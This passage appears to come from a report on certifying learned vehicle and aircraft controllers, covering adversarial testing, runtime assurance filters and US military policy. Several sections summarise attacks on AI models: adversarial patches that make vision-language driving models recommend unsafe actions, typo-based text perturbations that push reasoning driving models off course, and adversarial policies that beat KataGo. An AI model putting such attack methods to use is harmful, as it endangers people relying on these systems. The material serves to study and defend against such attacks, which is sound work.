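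Other researchers build similar filters into the search. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) scores each scenario on who is responsible and whether it is feasible. The share of infeasible scenarios stayed at or below 0.04% when the team swapped in other planners. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) tests drone navigation using only sensor disturbances that the drone's integrity monitors would accept as normal. Physical tests are a more direct check. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026), failures found in computer-rendered car interiors largely recurred in real ones.

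Together, these replies answer much of the objection for accidental disturbances, whose likelihood an engineer can roughly estimate, but they are irrelevant when someone causes the disturbance on purpose.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

Suppose a stray painted line beside the centreline misleads the taxiing system on half the runs where it appears, and such lines occur by accident on one run in 10 million. Accidental lines then add one failure per 20 million runs, which an authority might well accept. But if someone paints such a line on purpose, the failure rate on that taxiway rises to one in two.

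In the earlier formula, R = Σ P(c) r(c), the opponent now sets P(c). If the developer retrains the network to ignore painted lines, the opponent looks for another weakness. Last year's number of attacks is a poor guide to next year's because it depended on last year's network and on what opponents knew about it. The developer therefore has no stable failure rate to estimate, however many runs it records.

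A worst-case guarantee avoids the need for one. The two kinds of claim have different forms:

probabilistic: Σ P(c) r(c) ≤ ε

worst-case: r(c) = 0 for every c in C

The worst-case claim does not depend on P(c), so it holds against any opponent who stays inside the set C. Proofs about the taxiing system have this form. But if C allows each pixel to change by at most two grey levels, a painted line falls outside C and the guarantee does not cover it. The probabilistic claim can include painted lines, but only by assuming how often they occur. A worst-case requirement can also be too strict for natural hazards, since one failing condition in a trillion violates it.

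Authorities prefer a network to be frozen, but freezing it also helps an opponent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on the card game Liar's Poker, explains that playing against a fixed policy is a stationary problem, and that a small network can learn to exploit such a policy. An opponent with a copy of the certified system can practise against it for as long as necessary.

### Attacks on what a vehicle sees

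A printed pattern on a road sign can make a neural network miss the sign. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) prepared published attacks of this kind on public research models and tested them on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models other than the one used to prepare the attack. On the commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. However, some attacks worked every time on particular functions.

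Much of the difference probably comes from memory. Once these cars detect a sign, they keep it in memory until they have passed it, so an attack has to hide the sign whenever the car could detect it. If an attack has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 12% of the time. The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous, because the car has to detect it only once. With a 5% chance at each of the 20 moments, a false sign succeeds on 64% of approaches. The success rate on single images can therefore greatly overstate or understate the success rate against the whole car.

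Driving systems built on large vision-language models can still be fooled by adversarial patterns. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed such patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards. Three driving models then recommended the unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76% of images, compared with 4% to 6% without the pattern. The errors lasted six to eight consecutive images, or three to four seconds, which is too long for a system to filter out as a momentary glitch. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a pattern designed for printing raised one driving planner's rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%.

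Fernandez and colleagues argue that such weaknesses carry over reliably from simulation to physical systems. Wang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, although they prepared their attacks without access to the target. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed pattern in view of a real robot arm's camera cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials in each condition. In the team's other tests, blurring or compressing the images did not stop the attack. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), a defence that checks the camera image against the arm's position readings did better, raising success rates under three attacks in simulation from at most 7% to between 42% and 73%.

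Tests can also target a controller's text input. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) studied two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Random typing errors, scrambled words and odd capitals in the text input pushed the simulated car clearly further off course in 72% of drives with the older model and 48% with the newer one. Large changes in the path often came with little change in the written reasoning, so the reasoning was a poor warning. A simple spelling filter roughly halved the success rate of attacks on the older model's reasoning, from 84% to 43%, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues point out that the filter does not address attackers who adapt to it.

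### Strong players that lose to weak ones

The clearest evidence on adaptive opponents comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat it. It leads KataGo to form a ring of stones that the program wrongly treats as safe, then captures the ring.

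KataGo's developer added such positions to its training, and the program became almost immune to that adversary. After further training against the improved program, the adversary won 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences, each time with adversaries trained against the defended program. The win rates depend on how many search steps the program takes before each move:

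| Defence | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search often helped. But the adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on training its victim. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the same ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort, unlike defending against all of them. They expect open-ended tasks to be harder, because Go should be an easy case, with its exact rules and short list of legal moves.

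Later work on other games and on flight supports these findings. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against varied opponents made policies harder to exploit, but a dedicated exploiter eventually beat the policies from every method compared. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) found that drones trained against a single opponent did poorly against most others, and that training against a mixed population helped. A defence trial against one fixed opponent, human or machine, is therefore weak evidence of how a controller will perform against another, which is also a problem for military red teams.

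### When a search finds nothing

The 3/n bound does not apply to a search that finds no failure, because the search's runs are neither independent nor drawn from the mix of conditions in operation. The developer knows only that this search found no failure in this simulator with these parameters. For example, the taxiing search that found no failure at δ = 0.027 does not prove that 0.027 is safe, because it started from one point near the centreline and considered only two pushes per image.

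The Go experiments show how a failed search for weaknesses can mislead. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, three versions of the program held up fairly well against the adversaries trained to beat them. The final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that a driving system that passes the hardest test will not generally pass easier ones. An autopilot may stop correctly when another car is very close but pull out at the wrong moment when the car is further away. In ordinary engineering, testers often do rely on the hardest case, assuming for example that a bridge that holds a full load will also hold half of it.

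A search that finds no failures is more convincing if the same search can find weaknesses that are known to exist. When Fremont and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on a retrained TaxiNet, the method took about 1,200 runs to place 79% of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, the stretch with the crossing. If a later version passed that search, the developer would have good reason to think that the crossing no longer caused large errors. The search would provide little evidence about snow, because snow was not among the six parameters.

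## Runtime assurance: a verified backup around an unverified controller

A search can find some of a learned controller's failures but cannot prove that none remain. With runtime assurance, the developer accepts that the controller will sometimes give a dangerous command, and adds a simpler, trusted system to stop that command from doing harm.

F-16 fighters already carry a system of this kind, although the controller it supervises is a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for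 Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that this system contains no machine learning, but calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

### The Simplex design

A common form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while a system is running. An untrusted controller operates the vehicle under normal conditions. A trusted backup controller can bring the vehicle to a safe condition but does little else. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state, and a switching rule determines which controller is active. In the taxiing example, the neural network would guide the steering and the backup would apply the brakes.

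The developer then has to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switching rule. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this work gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and the developer does not have to repeat it when that controller changes. Road-test evidence, by contrast, loses much of its value with every software update.

The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision, which may be well before the untrusted controller has done anything visibly wrong. A popular rule is to simulate the untrusted controller a short time ahead and switch if the simulation ends in a collision. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples in which this rule fails. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and the monitor looks one second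 ahead. The monitor doesn't predict a collision until the wall is 20 metres away. If the backup then brakes at 6 m/s², the car still hits the wall at 12.6 m/s, or about 45 km/h.

### Safe sets and stopping distances

Engineers therefore distinguish the allowed set of states from the safe set. The allowed set contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment, such as the car being one metre from the wall at 20 m/s. The safe set is smaller and contains only states from which the backup can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

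The formal requirement is forward invariance. A set S is forward invariant under a given controller if a vehicle that starts in S never leaves it:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0

where x(t) is the state at time t. If S is forward invariant under the backup and lies inside the allowed set, a monitor can let the learned controller do anything it likes within S, provided that the backup takes over before the vehicle leaves.

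For a car at distance d from the wall, with speed v and braking deceleration a, the safety margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2a)

The safe set consists of the states with h ≥ 0. At 20 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking, the car needs 400/12, or about 33, metres to stop. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the remaining stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin h stays constant and the car cannot leave the safe set.

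On ice, the brakes may slow the car at only 2 m/s², and the stopping distance becomes 400/4, or 100 metres. A monitor built for a dry road still treats every distance above 33 metres as safe at this speed. If it waits until then to brake, the car hits the wall at 16 m/s, or about 59 km/h. The software behaves as its designers proved it would, but their proof assumed a dry road. Runtime assurance can make safety depend much less on the images the network was trained on, but safety then depends on whether the vehicle still moves as the monitor's model predicts.

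Few vehicles have such a simple formula for the safe set. The backup-set method calculates it as needed. The engineer first identifies a small set of states that are plainly safe, such as standing still clear of the wall. During operation, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state for T seconds. The state is safe if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in the small set. As a formula, the margin is

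h_S(x) = min { h_b(φ(T, x)), min over θ from 0 to T of h(φ(θ, x)) }

Here φ(θ, x) is the state that the backup reaches θ seconds after starting from x. The function h measures the margin to the limits, and h_b measures how far the final state lies inside the backup set. If h_S is zero or more, the backup can still keep the vehicle safe.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it can fly a loiter circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues note that a longer simulation makes more states usable but is more sensitive to noise and model errors. The computer checks only a finite number of points on the simulated path, so a strict guarantee needs an extra margin to cover the path between them.

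### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Simplex allows only two choices, and near the edge of the safe set it may switch rapidly between them. This "chatter" can wear out actuators, and passengers would notice a car that intervenes only by braking as hard as it can. Control barrier functions allow a more gradual intervention. The filter calculates how fast the margin h would shrink under the proposed command and requires that

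dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all.

For the car, let u be its acceleration, with braking as a negative value. The condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

With a speed of 20 m/s, a = 6 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
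|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 26.7 m | +2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 16.7 m | −1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 6.7 m | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 m | 0 | −6 m/s² |

If the learned controller commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 50 metres, the filter substitutes braking of 1 m/s², the nearest permitted command. If the controller is braking at 3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. An active set invariance filter finds the nearest permitted command by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

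This smoother filter is just as vulnerable to ice. At 20 m/s, it first requires braking at 53 metres, but a car on ice needs 100 metres to stop.

### ASTM F3269 and changes to the learned part

In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a standard on how to "safely bound" the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions, and in 2021 it revised the standard. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes the two versions as the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, discusses the reasoning behind the 2021 revision. Its authors include staff of the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center. Companies have begun to design for the standard. Logan (2025), writing for the defence company Shield AI, describes an internal project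 to build a monitor for its autonomy software that complies with the 2021 version.

The standard's "complex function" could be a neural network. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the aim is for the FAA to accept monitors built to the standard as sufficient protection. A developer could then keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle each time. This would greatly help developers of learned controllers, who retrain them often.

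Runtime assurance does not make the quality of the learned controller irrelevant, because real monitors and backups sometimes fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and that the protection fails for one in a million of those commands. An accident then happens about once in a billion hours. If a new version of the network, or a new airport, makes dangerous commands a hundred times as common, the accident rate also rises a hundredfold, even though the protection works as well as before. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

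### Arguing for military airworthiness

The US military judges airworthiness against a handbook of criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking et al., 2023) examines how a neural network controller with an active set invariance filter could meet these criteria. The handbook implicitly assumes that engineers can verify the control function itself against the vehicle. Rowanhill and colleagues instead propose verifying a simpler set of properties of the controller and vehicle, along with the properties of the filter, and arguing that these are enough.

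They reviewed the control-related criteria in sections 14 and 15 and found two that were impractical to meet directly with a complex network. Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazards, and criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan to verify every function of the processing system. For both, the team built a structured argument that all commands from the network pass through the filter, that the filter outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints, and that a fast and reliable algorithm exists for choosing such commands.

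The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Some are mathematical, such as the derivation of each barrier function and an analysis of whether the filter can satisfy all of them at once. Others concern the vehicle and its surroundings, including models of its motion, limits on outside disturbances and measurements of control delays. A developer who moves the aircraft to a windier place would have to check the disturbance limits again, even if the network and the filter stay the same.

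For criterion 14.3.3, the argument covers only hazards that the filter's constraints prevent. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around permitted airspace, does not support an argument about engine fires. Rowanhill and colleagues worked with an abstract design instead of a particular aircraft, and did not analyse sections 4 and 6 of the handbook, which concern systems and control behaviour. They propose a method of compliance for an authority to consider, and their paper does not report that any authority has accepted it.

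### Runtime assurance around the taxiing network

Under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, a team led by Collins Aerospace put a runtime assurance system around Boeing's camera-guided taxiing network. The system had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway while avoiding unnecessary stops.

Three monitors estimated the aircraft's sideways offset without using the network. The preferred one added up velocity readings from satellite navigation. Another used conventional image processing to find the centreline, and its estimate could also correct drift in the satellite-based monitor. The third added up acceleration measurements, for use when the other two were unavailable. A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commanded normal speed, slow or halt. The team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs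 that each matched its specification.

Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. Suppose the aircraft is 8 metres from the centreline of a runway that extends 10 metres to either side, and is pointing 10 degrees outward. If it brakes at 1 m/s² from its usual 5 m/s, it rolls 12.5 metres and stops 10.2 metres from the centreline, off the edge of the runway. If it brakes from 2.5 m/s, it rolls 3.1 metres and stops 8.5 metres from the centreline.

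The team tested the protection by deliberately using badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. Collins Aerospace also reports that the system intervened effectively when the learned component had a simulated defect.

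These tests are directly relevant to environment shift because the change of light affected the network but not the satellite or inertial readings. However, they are weak evidence about reliability because Cofer's presentation does not report the number of runs, missed interventions or unnecessary stops, or whether the demonstrations took place in a simulator or on an aircraft.

The aircraft still needs the network even though the monitors can measure its offset without it, because the monitors' task requires less accuracy. An estimate that is off by two metres is useless for holding the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but it may be good enough to stop the aircraft before it leaves the runway. Snow is a harder case because it could hide the centreline from both the network and the conventional image processing, so the protection would depend on satellite and inertial readings.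 Cofer himself asks whether engineers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

The design also included a monitor that, like the unfamiliar-input alarms discussed earlier, checked whether the current image resembled the training data. It was used to help decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. The decision to intervene was based on the predicted offset, so an unfamiliar image alone did not have to stop the aircraft.

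Boeing's later auto-taxi system relies on pilots to monitor it constantly (Boeing, 2025). Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing also demonstrated experimental taxi and runway-safety systems based on machine learning, in a joint project with EASA to establish what the regulatory requirements should be.

### A learned planner that needs protection

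The next phase of the DARPA work dealt with aircraft avoiding each other. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained a policy to plan a route around one other aircraft and back to the original course. They used a simplified two-dimensional simulator with cautious limits on turning, such as a maximum of 3 degrees per second when the real Cessna could manage 5. An existing autopilot then followed the planned waypoints and corrected for differences between the simulator and the aircraft.

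The policy succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 random simulations. In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. The team still considered the failure rate too high to use the policy alone and called for an added safety layer. They demonstrated the system live on a Cessna Caravan in 2021 but left the analysis of the flight data to a separate paper.

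*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes such a layer. A conventional backup planner produces its own route alongside the network's. The safety system predicts where both aircraft will go under each plan, checks the separation and selects a plan. The demonstration scenarios included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network, but Cofer again gives no success rates. Formal verification of the network had earlier found a case in which the aircraft did not turn away from an approaching aircraft that was already at the minimum distance.

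### Guardrails on the X-62A

The most detailed flight results for a barrier-based filter come from the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for research. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights with fourteen test points, flown with the Air Force Test Pilot School between 9 and 20 September 2024. The filter supervised a human pilot in these flights, not a learned policy. Learned policies have flown the X-62A in separate air-combat trials.

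Guardrails uses the backup-set method. Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, in whichever direction is shorter. Unlike Simplex, it blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−β max(0, h_S))

Here β is a positive constant that sets how early the system intervenes. λ is close to zero far inside the safe set, where the pilot has almost full control, and is 1 at the edge, where the backup has full control. The calculation needs no optimisation and no derivatives of the margin, which would take a lot of computation for an aircraft.

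The pilots tried to break the limits. When a pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g. In another test, the pilot tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and later to descend below a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. Guardrails also turned the aircraft away from a geofence and held it parallel to the boundary while the pilot tried to roll towards it.

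The hardest tests combined these limits. In one, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75 degrees to avoid the geofence. A level turn at bank angle φ produces a load of 1/cos φ, which is 3.9 g at 75 degrees, so the aircraft was close to its 4 g limit. During a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to violate a combination of limits, and the aircraft stayed above the floor and inside the geofence.

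Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen test points as successes, but the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails limited the command and assumed the aircraft would follow it with a simple delay, but the real response was more complicated and overshot. This is the same kind of error as the dry-road braking figure, with much milder consequences. The vehicle model also treated the aircraft as a point mass and ignored wind. Singletary and colleagues cite research on robots to argue that filters built on simplified models can still provide practical safety, but the formal guarantee applies only to the model.

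The aircraft also bounced gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene quite far above the floor. A stronger intervention near the limit would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control.

Even if the fourteen test points were independent random trials, fourteen successes would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. The pilots' deliberate attacks made the tests more demanding than ordinary flying, but the tests covered only one aircraft over less than two weeks. Because the theorem sets only mild conditions on the incoming commands, it would still apply if a neural network replaced the pilot. It does not establish how well the network would perform under such a filter. When the filter changes a command, the aircraft may reach states that the network never encountered in training, so the protection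 itself can cause an environment shift.

### Correcting a policy's inputs instead of its actions

A drone traffic simulation gives some evidence on how filters and learned policies interact. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, studied a policy that keeps delivery drones apart on crossing and merging routes. Once per second, it makes each drone slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The policy learned with accurate satellite positions and rarely let drones pass within 100 metres of each other, which counted as a near collision.

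Zongo and Wei then degraded the position and speed data, as tall buildings or deliberate interference might. At the worst level, each drone's position could be wrong by 60 metres along each axis and its speed by 2 m/s. They chose the errors that best hid the danger, making drones on a collision course seem further apart or seem to be moving away from each other.

They compared two remedies, which both start by calculating the most dangerous situation consistent with the data. If the designer assumes 70% of the maximum error, the calculation moves each drone 42 metres towards the other, which reduces the gap by 84 metres when they are on the same axis. The action filter then applies a barrier function. For two drones a distance r apart that are closing at speed c, one version is

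h = r² − 100² − 5rc

Suppose two drones appear to be 240 metres apart and closing at 20 m/s. The safety margin h is then 23,600, which looks safe. If the correction reduces the gap to 156 metres, h falls to −1,264. The action filter uses this corrected margin to decide whether to override the policy's command. The other remedy instead gives the corrected positions and speeds to the policy and accepts whatever command it produces.

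The action filter brought negligible benefit. Correcting the inputs cut near collisions by 90% on average, from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode of about 65 aircraft:

| Level of degradation | Near collisions per episode, policy alone | With corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' different time horizons. The barrier condition covers only the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve an encounter over a longer period, and an override can interrupt them. Corrected inputs make the other drone seem closer, so the policy can start the same sequence earlier. At moderate settings, the action filter seldom changed a command. At its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every command when the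 data were good, without making the traffic safer.

The action filter also assumes that the other drone will hold its speed over the next second, although every drone in the simulation can change speed, and this may be another reason for its poor results. Zongo and Wei do not conclude that action filters are ineffective in general. They designed this barrier by hand and added it after training, and the filter could choose only among three commands. Other researchers have had better results by training the barrier and the policy together.

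Zongo and Wei point out that only action filtering can provide a guarantee that does not depend on the policy. Input correction relies on the learned policy to respond sensibly, so a certification authority has no trusted backup to verify.

The benefit also depends on assuming the right size of error. When the designers assumed only 10% of the maximum, near collisions remained common once the real degradation reached 25%. Assuming too much causes false alarms and probably slows traffic. Even the 70% setting raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode when the data were accurate. Over 100 episodes per setting, that is an increase from about two near collisions to eight, and chance may explain part of it. The simulation also assumed that every drone had exact data on its own heading. An attacker who could falsify headings might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing and defeat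 the correction.

### What the guarantee depends on

A filter can enforce only limits that somebody has written down. In some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly because the system had no limits on its pitch or on the angle between its wings and the airflow. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding them. Developers can look for missing limits systematically. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues did this in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) for a learned autopilot that flies in formation with a crewed aircraft. They examined the interactions between the ground station, the lead aircraft and parts of the unmanned aircraft, identified commands that could be unsafe, and derived requirements from them. Some requirements, such as not surprising the driver behind, are still harder to write as a formula than staying 30 metres from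 the lead aircraft.

The monitor also has to measure the quantities in the formula. If a car's sensors miss a pedestrian, for example, the filter has no distance to use. For aircraft that land by camera, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation. A neural network locates several features in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The check tests whether these locations are consistent with a single aircraft position. A single misplaced runway corner would not fit with the other features, but the check could miss an error that shifts all the features consistently.

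Errors in the vehicle model can be easier to handle if they can be bounded. Engineers can design for the weakest brakes or the strongest gust they expect, and the guarantee then covers everything up to that limit. But they still have to choose the limit, and a road can be more slippery than they assumed.

Finally, the backup has to be available when the vehicle needs it. NASA tested this on an eight-rotor drone with an uncertified commercial autopilot, though not a learned one. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes 61 flights in which the safety system only recorded what it would have done, followed by 54 in which it could take control. The drone hovered if it came within 50 feet of a virtual building. If it lost its radio link, it flew to an assigned landing place. If it lost satellite navigation,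 it landed immediately because it could no longer navigate to that place. Before sending any command, the safety system checked that the autopilot could carry it out.

When several hazards arose together, the most urgent response took priority, with an immediate landing ranked highest. That ranking is sensible over an empty field, as in these tests, but landing at once may be the worst choice over a crowd. NASA's system therefore considered population density when assessing a possible loss of control.

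### Unnecessary interventions and tasks without a safe stop

A developer could protect the car on ice by assuming 2 m/s² of braking at all times. With an obstacle 40 metres ahead, the filter would limit the car to 13 m/s, or about 46 km/h, even though 22 m/s would be safe on a dry road. To the driver, the car would seem to keep slowing down for no reason, and the driver might switch the filter off if the design allowed it.

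A limited choice of backups also causes unnecessary interventions. A car travelling at 20 m/s can't stop within 30 metres of an obstacle, but it may be able to steer into an empty lane. If braking is the only backup, the filter has to intervene before the car gets that close, even if the learned controller was about to change lanes safely. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that safe switching rules can have this problem, and they use reinforcement learning to find better rules. In most of their simulated scenarios, the new rules let the untrusted controller operate for significantly more of the time. They prove that the best rule is safe if its score under a specially designed reward is not negative, but the proof assumes a model with a finite number of states and discrete steps.

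In some tasks, stopping is dangerous or impossible, so the minimal risk condition must be something else. An aircraft on final approach can abandon the landing and climb away, but this backup needs enough engine power and clear airspace ahead. A loiter circle is safe only while the fuel lasts, which is why Hobbs and colleagues include fuel among the limits in their spacecraft example.

Other vehicles can also leave a drone without a backup. A drone that slows down to avoid one neighbour may come too close to the one behind it. Even if each limit is easy to satisfy by itself, there may be no command that satisfies both. In that case, Zongo and Wei's action filter chooses the command that breaks the condition least, which is reasonable but no longer carries a guarantee.

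## Military flight trials and operational tests

In air combat, each side tries to leave the other with no safe manoeuvre. Armed forces therefore have to judge a learned controller for an environment that includes opponents trying to defeat it. The state also pays for a military aircraft's development, flies it and decides whether it is safe enough, whereas in civil aviation the manufacturer, the airline and the authority are separate organisations.

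This arrangement lets a government weigh risk against military need and accept dangers in wartime that no civil authority would. But the service that wants an aircraft also has influence over the people who test it. Partly to counter this, in 1983 the US Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation who is independent of the services and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

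### Developmental tests, operational tests and airworthiness

In developmental tests, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. The Department of Defense gives guidance on this stage for learned systems in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and in a companion volume on autonomous systems. In operational tests, military users operate the system under realistic conditions, and testers judge whether it helps them accomplish the mission. An airworthiness release permits an aircraft in a stated configuration to fly within stated limits, but it does not establish that the aircraft is useful in war. In the United States, the release relies on MIL-HDBK-516C, discussed earlier.

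Suppose an air force installed the taxiing network, with its monitors, on a transport aircraft. Developmental testers might measure whether the estimated offset is within half a metre of the true one. The airworthiness authority would ask whether the monitors and brakes keep the aircraft on the runway when the network is wrong. Operational testers might ask whether crews can launch ten aircraft at dawn from a damaged base while an enemy jams satellite navigation. The system could pass the first two tests and fail the operational one, because jamming would disable the preferred monitor and the aircraft might keep stopping.

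### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and cyber weapons.

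Unlike the FAA's failure calculation, the directive's definition of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, along with coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations. The directive also specifies that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". A car in difficulty can usually stop at the roadside, but if a weapon stopped whenever it was uncertain, an enemy could defeat it by creating uncertainty.

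Testing, training and doctrine together must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or request more input from the operator.

Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the previous edition used the word "ensure" and considers the new wording a softer requirement. The new wording is also more realistic, since no finite set of tests can guarantee how a learned controller will respond to a countermeasure that nobody has invented yet. The directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains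 no figure like the FAA's one in a billion.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. An approval therefore depends on the expected countermeasures as well as the weather and terrain. The enemy can change its countermeasures at any time, and a unit may first learn of a new one when a mission fails. For this reason, the officials must also verify before fielding that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's environment, data and use.

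The directive addresses such changes mainly by requiring testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data. This is sensible against an adaptive enemy, but every retraining weakens the evidence from earlier tests, as with software updates to cars. After a change, testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states, such as searching, tracking or engaging. A retrained network could keep the same operating states but recognise different objects as targets, so checking only for new states would miss the most important change.

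The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

### The manual for operational tests

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to run operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024, together with its parent instruction, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. EASA's Issue 02 also left out reinforcement learning.

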